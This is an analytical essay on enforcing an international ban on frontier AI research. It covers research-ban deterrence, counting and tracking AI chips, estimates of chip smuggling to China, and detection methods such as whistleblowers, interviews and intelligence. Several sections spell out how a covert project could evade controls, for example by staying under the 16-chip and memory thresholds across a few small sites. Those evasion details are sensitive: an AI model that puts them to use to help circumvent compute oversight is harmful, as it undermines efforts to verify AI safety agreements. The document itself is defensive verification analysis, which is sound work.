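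Under a training-only ban, lawful laboratories would sort good ideas from bad ones for a covert project. If the MIRI draft had no rules on research, these laboratories could test new methods in runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP and publish which ones worked. The covert project could read the results and go straight to its breakout. Under a research ban, the project could still have ideas, but it would have to find the good ones by itself, on whatever chips it had hidden. This seems to me the strongest part of the argument that a research ban makes secrecy harder, because it holds even if ideas are easy to come up with.

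### How many people matter?

The argument also depends on the project involving enough people that one of them might talk, or that outsiders might notice their disappearance from public life. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors named in six announcements and papers, then raised the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic that don't publish comparable lists. They think the group critical to progress is much smaller, probably in the hundreds. Their evidence includes an interview in which David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute".

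Wider definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the main hardware companies, and perhaps tens of millions have some basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher's later paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure for relevant researchers, but stresses that the skills needed to advance the frontier are rare.

Luan's number counts only the people a company would trust with very expensive hardware, which depends partly on track record. Plenty of others could presumably do useful work in a covert project, and a government with ten years could train new researchers who aren't on any list. The list of critical people would be most useful in the first years of an agreement and would slowly go out of date.

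The contributor lists are a more useful guide to the size of a project. The papers for three strong Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, each name between 168 and 199 people. At the made-up leak rate of 0.02% per person per month, a project of 200 people would have an 85% chance of exposure over four years. Those teams could also read everyone else's research, so a project cut off from the field would need more people or more time to get equally far. AI systems that do research could sharply reduce the number of people needed, which would weaken this part of the argument more than any other.

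### Whom would the law deter?

A research ban would reduce research partly by making it a crime. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its level before the agreement, because most people and companies obey the law, investors avoid legal risk, and the work would carry a stigma. The figure isn't based on a dataset, and Scher calls it informal, speculative and sensitive to whether people believe in the enforcement. According to the notes to the MIRI draft, most researchers also want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens".

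Progress would slow by a smaller proportion than effort fell. Gan's model assumes that research has diminishing returns, so that four times the compute only doubles the pace. If effort in general behaved like that, cutting it to 10% would leave about a third of the old pace, and cutting it to 1% would leave a tenth. Progress that used to take one year would take three to ten years. That is a large delay, but a smaller one than Scher's percentages might suggest.

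Bills in the United States and Britain seek to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The American bill, Sanders–Casar, threatens developers with 20 years in prison, according to the full headline of TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026). Long sentences may matter less than they appear to. Scher cites the criminologist Daniel Nagin, whose reviews of the evidence find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more consistently than the severity of the punishment. If so, the deterrent would be weak where violations are hard to detect, such as in a small private experiment.

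Stigma isn't guaranteed either. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposes the bill, even though he is a prominent critic of the AI industry, has called for an AI agency and can see the case for a temporary pause. He objects to a permanent research ban that one country imposes on itself. If people this sympathetic to restricting AI thought a ban illegitimate, many working researchers would too, and they would be slower to report a colleague. A temporary ban that rival countries also had to obey might get more support.

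None of this applies directly to a covert project run by the government that is supposed to enforce the law. Scher's 1–10% is a guess about worldwide effort, and the remaining effort could well include the most dangerous projects. The law would still hurt such a project indirectly by shrinking the open research it could copy. It might also make recruitment harder. A government would have to ask skilled people to do something that their profession and most of the world regarded as a grave crime, and anyone who refused would know about the project. A footnote to the MIRI draft suggests that states might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Researchers might then have to worry about arrest abroad or after a change of government.

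### What verifiers would still miss

Critics can object that a research ban forbids work nobody can detect, and Scher largely agrees about small experiments. A cluster of around 8 H100s is more than an ordinary consumer owns but small enough to be "effectively undetectable", and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters in the world. Scher and colleagues expect that a determined intelligence service would notice a large effort with many researchers and chips, but they don't say the same of a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary hardware.

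For the next several years, it seems reasonable to expect that small teams using today's methods would be slow and would eventually need a bigger cluster to find out whether their ideas worked. This argument is much weaker for a new approach that needs few chips, and it also weakens with time. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), better algorithms would probably let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware in the long run. A research ban would postpone this, but may not prevent it if some research continues in secret.

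The ban could still be worth having despite these gaps. A law that misses some small teams may still stop most of them, and the chance that one of them finds a breakthrough depends on how many are looking. Fewer teams would also publish, so a team that found something would be less likely to share it.

### Would a ban drive the work underground?

A ban would put some researchers out of work, and a covert project could hire them. Governments had the same worry about unemployed nuclear scientists after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1994 they set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep those scientists in peaceful work. Scher and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI researchers. Paying a few thousand people well to do something else would cost far less than companies now spend on AI, but it would not satisfy someone who believes that nothing is more important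 than building superintelligence.

Secret work may also be more dangerous than open work. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* is about companies that hide their progress from the public, but its main concern also applies here. In a secret project, only a few dozen people might be responsible for judging whether the latest AI could be trusted. Outside scientists could not check their work, and the staff would be under pressure to finish before they were caught. A research ban would remove the open projects first and leave the secret ones, so the average remaining project would probably be less safe.

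To judge how a research ban affects the total danger to the rest of the world, it has to be compared with a ban on training alone. A government willing to break a training-only ban would also hide its final training run, the stage at which the system becomes dangerous. Just as few people would check the result, and the government would get there sooner by using methods published elsewhere. Driving research underground therefore increases the danger mainly if it turns projects that would have stayed lawful into secret ones. A state might do this if it had been content with lawful research but was unwilling to stop research altogether. Nobody has good evidence on how many states would react that way.

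### Losing sight of the frontier

A successful ban would leave compliant states knowing less and less about what a covert project could do. If research stopped in 2027, by 2037 nobody outside such a project would know how many chips a dangerous system needed. Verifiers would still be searching for clusters above a size they chose in 2027. If a covert project had cut the number of chips needed a hundredfold, it could use a much smaller building than the ones they were looking for.

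Under a training-only ban this is less of a problem, because open research keeps showing what is possible. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, relies on that. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A argues that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent projects, which would have far more hardware. The covert project would then be behind the lawful laboratories, which would have a fair idea of its capabilities. Under a halt, the lawful laboratories stop advancing, so even a slow covert project eventually passes them.

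The disadvantage, which Plan A acknowledges, is that the covert project learns everything too. A participant in the discussion *Additional research for Plan A* writes, "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". Whether Plan A is better than a ban depends largely on how much a covert project could do with the chips it has. If published methods and a hidden cluster were enough to build something catastrophic, the lawful laboratories' lead would offer little protection.

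Supporters of a ban have discussed an alternative, a "shadow" project in which an international authority would run a small, closely supervised research team with about as many chips as a covert project might plausibly have. The team would try to make the same progress a cheat could make and report how far it got. If it found a way to do a 10²⁴ FLOP job with only 10²³ FLOP, the authority could lower its thresholds and search for smaller clusters. The authority could also learn what forbidden experiments look like from the outside, such as how they use power or what equipment they need.

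The estimate would be rough, because the authority would have to guess how many chips the covert project had, and one team might miss a discovery that another would make. A shadow project that made no progress would be weak evidence that nobody else had made any, while a success would be more informative because it would prove that progress was possible.

The team would also be doing the research that the agreement exists to prevent. Its discoveries could leak, including to covert projects run by the governments supervising it. The authority could reduce the danger by limiting the team to measuring efficiency in small models and forbidding it to build a capable system. But this would make the estimate less accurate, since the most important discoveries may show their value only at scale. If the team did work at scale, it might build the system that everyone feared. People who support a halt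 think nobody yet knows how to supervise such a project safely.

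## How many AI chips could stay hidden?

A covert project can work only as fast as its chips allow, and verifiers can estimate roughly, without finding the project, the most chips it could have. They count the AI chips that factories have made, subtract those that inspectors have located, and treat the rest as possibly hidden. This gives an upper limit, because some of those chips will be broken or unaccounted for only because of bad records.

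### Counting chips

New chips are the easiest to count because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these sites could follow each AI chip from the factory to its data centre, but they would also need access to China's growing chip industry. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build secretly today. That may change if simpler chips eventually become enough to violate a ban, but the factory would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

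Chips that companies sold before the agreement are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. That leaves between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips with no known owner.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, either. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify the facilities that house just 15% of the total. But it looked only for large sites and had only public sources. Governments could also demand sales records, search buildings and question employees.

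Once someone has found the chips, verifiers have to keep track of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to do this, one of which is for inspectors to visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras that would show anyone removing them. This needs physical access but no new technology.

Alternatively, a chip can prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. This method reveals less about the site, but each chip has to identify itself with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so this approach probably requires chips that are harder to tamper with.

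### Why track chips instead of buildings?

Scher and colleagues think that AI data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, and that governments could locate large sites within days or weeks. Satellites reliably detect facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The cooling equipment is their most distinctive feature. Satellites might miss facilities that use less power. At the same power per chip, a 16-chip cluster would use about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home chargers for electric cars.

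Scher and Thiergart doubt that electricity use would reveal a secret site, because the site would probably use too little. By one 2023 estimate, the world had about 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts, and many of them could house a hidden cluster. AI chips look much like other computer hardware, and owners often keep both in the same building. A project could also divide its chips. If it spread 100,000 H100-equivalents evenly over a dozen sites, each site would be too small for satellites to detect reliably.

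For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centres but expect tracking chips to be more reliable. Every AI chip comes from one of a few factories, wherever it ends up. But tracking chips requires an accurate count at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if no new chips can escape tracking, verifiers have to search for hidden ones only when states join the agreement. Any chips they miss then could stay hidden for as long as they work.

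### Smuggling to China

Nobody has tried to account for every AI chip in the world. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the smuggling that gets around those restrictions is the nearest thing to a real test. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates how many chips smugglers had moved by the end of 2025.

One of its two methods is to count chips as they leave legitimate supply chains outside China. Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 alleging that chips had been diverted. The cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost 90% of this. Prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Another 111,000 seem to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a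 Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

The other method estimates sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers advertise them. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the estimated number of chips each sold in a year (204 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

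| Method | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion from outside China | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale inside China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time and a third of China's.

The diversion estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that authorities and journalists detect, and nobody has measured that share. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, although a footnote gives the top of the range as 60%. Evidence that investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud influenced this assumption. If the true rate is 10%, there are ten smuggled chips for every one in the known cases, compared with 1.25 if the rate is 80%. Because the 25% rate is an assumption, citing this study as evidence that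 authorities catch a quarter of smuggled chips would be circular.

The resale estimate has a similar weakness, because the top of its range for sales per dealer is almost 60 times the bottom. Epoch AI took that range from earlier work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) reported 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

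The two methods roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring. But Epoch AI averaged their simulated results, and the narrower range that results is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. Both methods depend on what reporters managed to see, and they probably count some of the same chips. A ChinaTalk analyst's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents is also close, but it also builds on the CNAS model.

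Trade records can reveal some of the traffic. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, equal to 0.5% of the value of the hardware in the Supermicro case.

Smuggling on this scale should be harder under a working agreement. China's government has little reason to help the United States enforce export controls, but an agreement would require it to collect the chips and admit inspectors. If it wanted to cheat, however, it could use its intelligence services to acquire and hide chips, and it wouldn't need to advertise, so investigators would have no dealers to count.

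### What Nvidia told the Senate

In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Huang had long denied the smuggling and had never before acknowledged it publicly, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

The admission makes it harder to argue that the chips Epoch AI counted don't exist, but it provides no new number. McGuire (2026) complains in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and never got a figure. Huang also maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer that was diverting them. Without a new figure, Epoch AI's median and its uncertainty stay the same for now.

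The Megaspeed case is a useful example of chip accounting. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference suggests that about 50,000 chips may be missing, but it doesn't show where they went or whether there is an innocent explanation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

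Nvidia's inspections also depended on the customer's cooperation. Huang testified that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine certain boxes in its data centres (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia could respond only by ending sales, which it did in June 2025, but Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips from other Nvidia customers. International inspectors would need the right to open the boxes and would have to follow each chip through every resale.

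Nvidia has since deployed Fleet Intelligence, which helps identify where its chips are. This could make the first count under an agreement easier, but Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, concedes that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asks for a partnership with government. Governments that distrust each other would also want to check the technology themselves before relying on what a company tells them.

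### Forecasts under an agreement

Scher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape an agreement like the MIRI draft. Some might come from owners who hid chips before it took effect, and others from people who pooled large numbers of gaming chips. Scher thinks this would probably be too few to be a major concern, but admits it is hard to predict.

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* supplement on covert projects estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China begins a competent effort to divert chips a year before the deal and that the United States enforces the deal well.

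Online discussions of that forecast cite two different chip counts. One is a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which the project describes as "before accounting for detection". The other is about 500,000, the number of chips the covert project has in one branch of the scenario. These counts are 0.75% and 0.25% of the roughly 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029 in the scenario, and both fit within the published range.

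To make the forecasts comparable, the table converts Scher's guess to a share of the 20.2 million chips that exist now, and converts the AI Futures Project's shares to numbers of chips in 2029.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | about 1.3% to 7% |
| Scher, hidden under an agreement | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.05% to 2.5% |
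| AI Futures Project, hidden under Plan A | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1% to 1.4% |

Scher and the AI Futures Project expect inspectors to miss nearly the same share of the world's AI chips. Scher's estimate of the number of hidden chips is much lower, mostly because it assumes a smaller world total. If the share stays the same, an agreement that begins in 2029 would leave about ten times as many chips hidden as one that began at the end of 2025.

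Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that verifiers could track down 98.5% of chips, and Rodriguez and Cox mention that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that owners could declare. Both summarise the AI Futures Project's work, so neither adds independent support for its forecast.

Epoch AI's 3% is the only one of these figures based on actual cases, and it is above both forecasts' ranges. But smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden. Many presumably went to Chinese companies that use them in ordinary data centres, where a government that wanted to comply could find them fairly quickly. If the government wanted to cheat, it could take those chips before anyone counted them, and it might already know who had them. A hidden share of around 1% therefore seems plausible, though the smuggling record doesn't rule out a few percent.

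### What could hidden chips do?

Sixteen H100s can perform 15,840 trillion operations a second, or 990 trillion each. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data or for one another, so they do less useful work than this. Scher and Thiergart use 40% as an example of average use in training. The time a run takes is then

time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4).

Sixteen chips would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where the MIRI draft requires a report. The drafters' figure of 7.3 days matches the time needed if each chip delivers its full 990 trillion operations per second. The next table gives results for larger clusters.

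| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 × 10²³ |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 1.25 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1.25 × 10²⁷ |
| 500,000 | 84 minutes | 6.2 × 10²⁷ |

The draft forbids runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Even at the bottom of Scher's range, a covert project could reach that total in three days, and in a year it could do about 40 times as much computation as DeepSeek-V3 needed. Chip accounting therefore can't guarantee that nobody exceeds the cap, but it can keep a covert project far smaller than the projects companies would otherwise be running. Whether that is enough depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs, which nobody knows.

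These totals also assume that the project uses every chip for a single run. A real project might use most of its chips for experiments, or for running AI systems that help do the research. A shortage of compute would slow all of this down. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now.

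In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, so a covert project with 500,000 would have 1/200 as much compute for this work as everyone else combined. If every tenfold cut in compute slowed progress sixfold, the covert project would go about 60 times slower. The ends of the AI Futures Project's range for that slowdown give 18 and 120 times. Gan's milder assumption, that a quarter of the compute halves the pace, gives 14 times. These estimates extend both rules well beyond a single tenfold cut, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest why the AI Futures Project thinks a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

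A decade is a long time to keep chips hidden, but a halt might have to last longer. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one project member imagines a covert effort with 100,000 chips during a halt. By 2040, that effort might have made AI development ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research.

A critic of Plan A replied that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use, so a project that couldn't replace them would gradually shrink. Scher also expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall as they wear out, but doesn't know of good estimates of how long this takes. If chips fail at a steady rate and last five years on average, about 14% would still work after ten years, so a stock of 100,000 would fall to about 14,000. A tenfold gain in efficiency would more than make up for that loss. The project could also keep some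 chips switched off as spares.

### Training on many small sites

A covert project might not need a large data centre. In distributed training, chips at many sites work on different parts of the training data and regularly combine their updates to the model over the internet. This is normally slow, because models have many parameters and the updates are therefore large. The MIRI draft relies partly on that difficulty. It counts chips as one cluster if the connection between them is faster than 25 gigabits a second, which is slower than the links inside AI data centres but faster than almost any home connection.

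MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that this left a loophole. The draft forbade splitting one job across separate sites, whatever the speed of the connection between them. But each site could stay below the 16-chip limit, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

MIRI simulated such networks and proposed a second limit, on memory. A site would have to register if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Each site has to hold the model, or a large part of it, in memory during training. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could hold a big model while staying under the limit on computing power. According to MIRI, the memory limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and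 require five times as many sites.

The extra sites may matter more than the cost, which a determined government could probably afford. MIRI expects a frontier-scale network to need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one for setup and maintenance. Any of those technicians could report the project. Inspectors who found one site might also trace its connections to others, although the project could disguise its traffic.

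If each of 10,000 sites had a 0.1% chance of exposing the network, and the risks were independent, the chance that none of them did would be about 1 in 22,000. MIRI concludes that such a network would be very unlikely to stay secret. This seems right, even though MIRI's simulator extrapolates from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried.

Smaller violations would be harder to detect. Five sites with 16 H100s each, running at 40% utilization, could together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a year if slow connections between them caused no delays. With delays, somewhat more sites could do it. The memory limit wouldn't affect them, because 16 H100s have exactly the amount it allows. With the same 0.1% risk of detection per site, a network of five would have a 99.5% chance of going unnoticed. It would contain 80 chips, far too few for anyone to notice missing from a count of 20 million.

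## How could verifiers find an undeclared project?

A covert project that is too small to show up in a count of chips still needs people, and verifiers can look for traces of their recruitment, their pay and their absence from other work. Scher lists eight ways to detect or prevent covert projects, in order of priority: whistleblowers, intelligence on known targets, intelligence on unknown targets, interviews, international search warrants and inspections, public orders from leaders, lie detection, and sting operations.

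Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best, but this is an informal judgement, without measured detection rates for any of the eight methods. The ranking also takes account of cost, privacy and ease of setup, so whistleblowers may come first partly because a reporting line is cheap and intrudes on almost nobody.

### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower programme depends on what insiders know. According to Baker and colleagues, the people who might know about an undeclared data centre include the researchers, the officials who ordered the work, builders, maintenance staff, suppliers, and employees who handle purchasing and contracts.

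Many of these people could report a violation without understanding the research. Under the MIRI draft, an undeclared cluster above the 16-chip limit is a violation whatever its use, so an electrician who has seen the racks knows enough to report it. If a project stays below that limit, perhaps only the researchers and a few officials would know anything was wrong.

Article X of the draft covers all of these people, along with relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk. It forbids governments and employers from punishing them, voids any contract that would stop them from reporting, and requires secure channels that people can use anonymously. Scher and colleagues hope some insiders would come forward because they fear superintelligence. That seems likely in a project that drafts people in a hurry, but a careful government would try to recruit people who don't share this fear.

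Reporting channels have to work even in a country that watches its citizens closely. Baker and colleagues point out that the usual tools for private communication, such as Tor, don't protect someone who is on camera or using a compromised computer. They suggest that states periodically send relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifiers have secured. Every visit would last the same length of time, so nobody would stand out by staying to talk. A state might leave out the people who know most, or send impostors. Verifiers could compare the visitors with publication records and test whether they know their supposed jobs, and an impostor could also report the deception.

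These visits would suit declared companies best. A government won't put the staff of a secret laboratory on the list, so verifiers would have to hope that someone with an ordinary job had noticed something. A chip supplier, for example, might know of a delivery missing from the declarations without realising that it matters. This is why Baker and colleagues would let employees check the declarations relevant to their own work.

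The usual model for rewards is the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The programme pays informants 10–30% of the penalties the government collects, and Scher reports that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the informants received $83 million.

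A covert state project might never pay a fine, so an AI agreement would need another source of money to reward informants. It could pay them a share of the value of any hidden hardware they expose. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, a cluster of 1,000 chips is worth $31 million, so the SEC's rate of 10–30% would give an informant roughly $3 million to $9 million. But this formula would pay least for exposing small projects, which are the hardest to find in other ways. A fixed reward for any confirmed violation would avoid that problem. Requiring verifiers to confirm the informant's story independently before paying would also discourage false accusations.

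Scher and colleagues leave payments to informants out of their draft, noting that governments may see them as rewarding their citizens for defecting. But the draft requires countries to offer informants and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit. American precedents include a 1949 law that let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year, with their immediate families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. The refugee convention might not cover someone who reported an AI project, so states may need to amend or supplement it.

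Asylum helps only informers who can leave the country. A government running a secret project could refuse its staff passports or keep their families in the country, and it could also break any promise not to punish informers. Defectors exposed some earlier weapons programmes despite such risks, but an agreement shouldn't rely on people being that brave.

The draft's confidentiality rules also conflict. The technical body must protect informants' identities, but it must also give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer reported a Chinese project, the Chinese government would presumably get the report with the name removed. In a project with 30 staff, the details alone might identify the engineer. The draft could fix this by requiring the body to withhold each report from the country accused in it.

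National laws would need changes too. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the most important American protection for employees of leading AI companies is a California statute that covers reports of lawbreaking made to a government agency or within the company. A research ban would make covert research illegal, so the statute would cover reports of it. But federal law gives people immunity for revealing trade secrets only if they do so in confidence to an American official or a lawyer, and only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so the immunity wouldn't cover disclosures to an international inspectorate. Employees may also have signed nondisclosure agreements, which can frighten people into silence even when a court would refuse to enforce them.

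Leaders could make reporting easier by stating publicly that secret AI development is a serious offence, even under orders. Scher cites a precedent from 1973, when James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, directed all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such a directive wouldn't show verifiers whether a project exists, and a dishonest leader could issue one as cover. But it would give junior officials a reason to refuse if they were later asked to join a covert project.

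### Following money, messages and people

Intelligence agencies can use intercepted communications, financial records and human sources to watch companies and researchers they already consider risky, without waiting for an insider to come forward. Scher suggests looking for money spent on renting AI chips or hiring researchers. Either could reveal a project before it has built anything.

Governments could ask banks to flag large purchases of AI hardware. American banks must already report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in the early 2010s in which one bank's report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and resulted in several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million.

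Financial intelligence seems better suited to catching companies and private groups than to catching the state projects that worry Scher most. A private group could hide its spending behind shell companies, but it would still have to use banks that report to regulators. A government can pay for a project out of a secret budget and use chips it already owns. Financial intelligence might still catch a state project that had to buy equipment abroad.

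Verifiers who don't know whom to watch first have to work out who would be useful to a covert project. Article IX of the MIRI draft suggests monitoring the current employment of people who worked in restricted research before the ban. Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It* would also monitor their whereabouts. If several experts in training large models left their jobs and moved to the same remote town, an intelligence agency would have reason to investigate.

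Verifiers could also look for researchers who stop publishing, though this clue would be much less useful under a ban. While research is legal, it is unusual for a productive scientist to stop publishing. Under a ban, almost everyone in the field would have to stop publishing on the restricted topics, so members of a covert project would look like their former colleagues who complied. Verifiers would have to find out what each person was doing instead, which is harder to check and more intrusive. A government could also give its covert researchers plausible jobs in permitted fields, such as medical AI, as cover.

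Public sources would work better against people who make little effort to hide, such as researchers who reject the ban and openly organise events. The IAEA already searches scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and an AI agency could easily do the same.

For everything else, Scher would rely on the kinds of human and signals intelligence that agencies have used to look for secret weapons programmes. AI research is probably harder to detect because it leaves little physical trace.

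Arms control treaties since the 1970s have protected this kind of monitoring, and the MIRI draft borrows their language. Countries would promise not to interfere with one another's national technical means (satellites, sensors and intercepts) and not to deliberately conceal activities from them. Hiding a data centre from satellites would therefore be a violation in itself, but the draft doesn't explain how to distinguish such concealment from the ordinary secrecy around a military base.

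Intelligence is also harder to share than to collect, because a government that reveals what it knows may expose the spy or intercepted cable that supplied the information. Scher and colleagues propose a special division to receive intelligence. The division might follow the rule, used by many intelligence services, that nobody may pass on information without permission from the agency that supplied it. This could persuade governments to contribute more, but other countries might then have to accept an accusation without seeing the evidence.

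Baker and colleagues argue that a country with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, because each would have a strong interest in catching the other. This is reasonable for a project that one of them runs alone, but it wouldn't help against a project they ran together. Either country might also keep quiet about a secret project it found in exchange for a concession.

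Police also use sting operations, in which an undercover officer pretends to offer or seek something illegal. They have used stings against drug dealers, terrorists and people buying materials for weapons of mass destruction. In Scher's version, agents would pretend to recruit for a covert project to see which researchers would join, or ask chip owners to rent out hardware unlawfully.

Stings are unlikely to find a state project directly, since a government can recruit through its own security services. They may still make recruitment harder, because a researcher who gets a mysterious job offer would have to wonder whether it came from an undercover agent. A government might treat a foreign sting on its territory as espionage, so most stings would probably have to be domestic. Stings could also tempt people into crimes they wouldn't otherwise have considered.

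### Interviews

Verifiers could also question researchers and officials, hoping that somebody would accidentally reveal a project. Anyone hiding one would need a convincing account of what they had been doing since the ban began. If six members of a covert project claimed to have spent two years on medical imaging, interviewers could ask each of them about the same meetings, failed experiments and colleagues. The more people the project involved, the harder it would be to keep their stories consistent.

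*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible and estimates that each would take less than a year to prepare. Neither needs new technology. Interviewing 5,000 researchers once a year would mean about 20 interviews every working day, which is demanding but possible for a well-funded agency. The authority would also learn each year which researchers had failed to turn up.

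Chemical weapons inspectors already have the right to question anyone who works at a site, under the treaty's general verification rules (*Part II* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). But representatives of the inspected country are present and may object to questions they consider irrelevant. If the lead inspector insists, the country answers in writing. Inspectors can record a refusal in their report but cannot compel an answer.

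Under Article IX of the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Researchers need some protection, because a foreign interviewer might try to recruit them as spies or steal commercial secrets. But having their own government in the room would make it almost impossible for honest researchers to report a secret project.

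Holding interviews on neutral ground, with guarantees of safety, would help. Baker and colleagues also suggest having an employee check declarations on a computer while a representative of each side sits in the room, unable to see the screen or keyboard. If the employee could flag a discrepancy on the same computer, the government's observer could prevent an improper conversation without learning what the employee had reported.

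Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as three separate layers of verification. Suppose each had a 50% chance of exposing a project. If the layers were fully independent, a project would evade all three 12.5% of the time. But a small, loyal and closely watched team would be hard to expose by any of these methods. If all three failed in the same cases, a project would escape half the time, and the second and third layers would add nothing. The actual overlap is presumably somewhere between these extremes, but nobody knows where.

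### Could a lie detector help?

A reliable lie detector would make interviews far more useful, and verifiers could even ask a country's leaders whether they had a covert project. The polygraph, the best-known lie detector, records signs of stress such as changes in breathing, pulse and sweating. The CIA and the National Security Agency require all their personnel to take polygraph tests.

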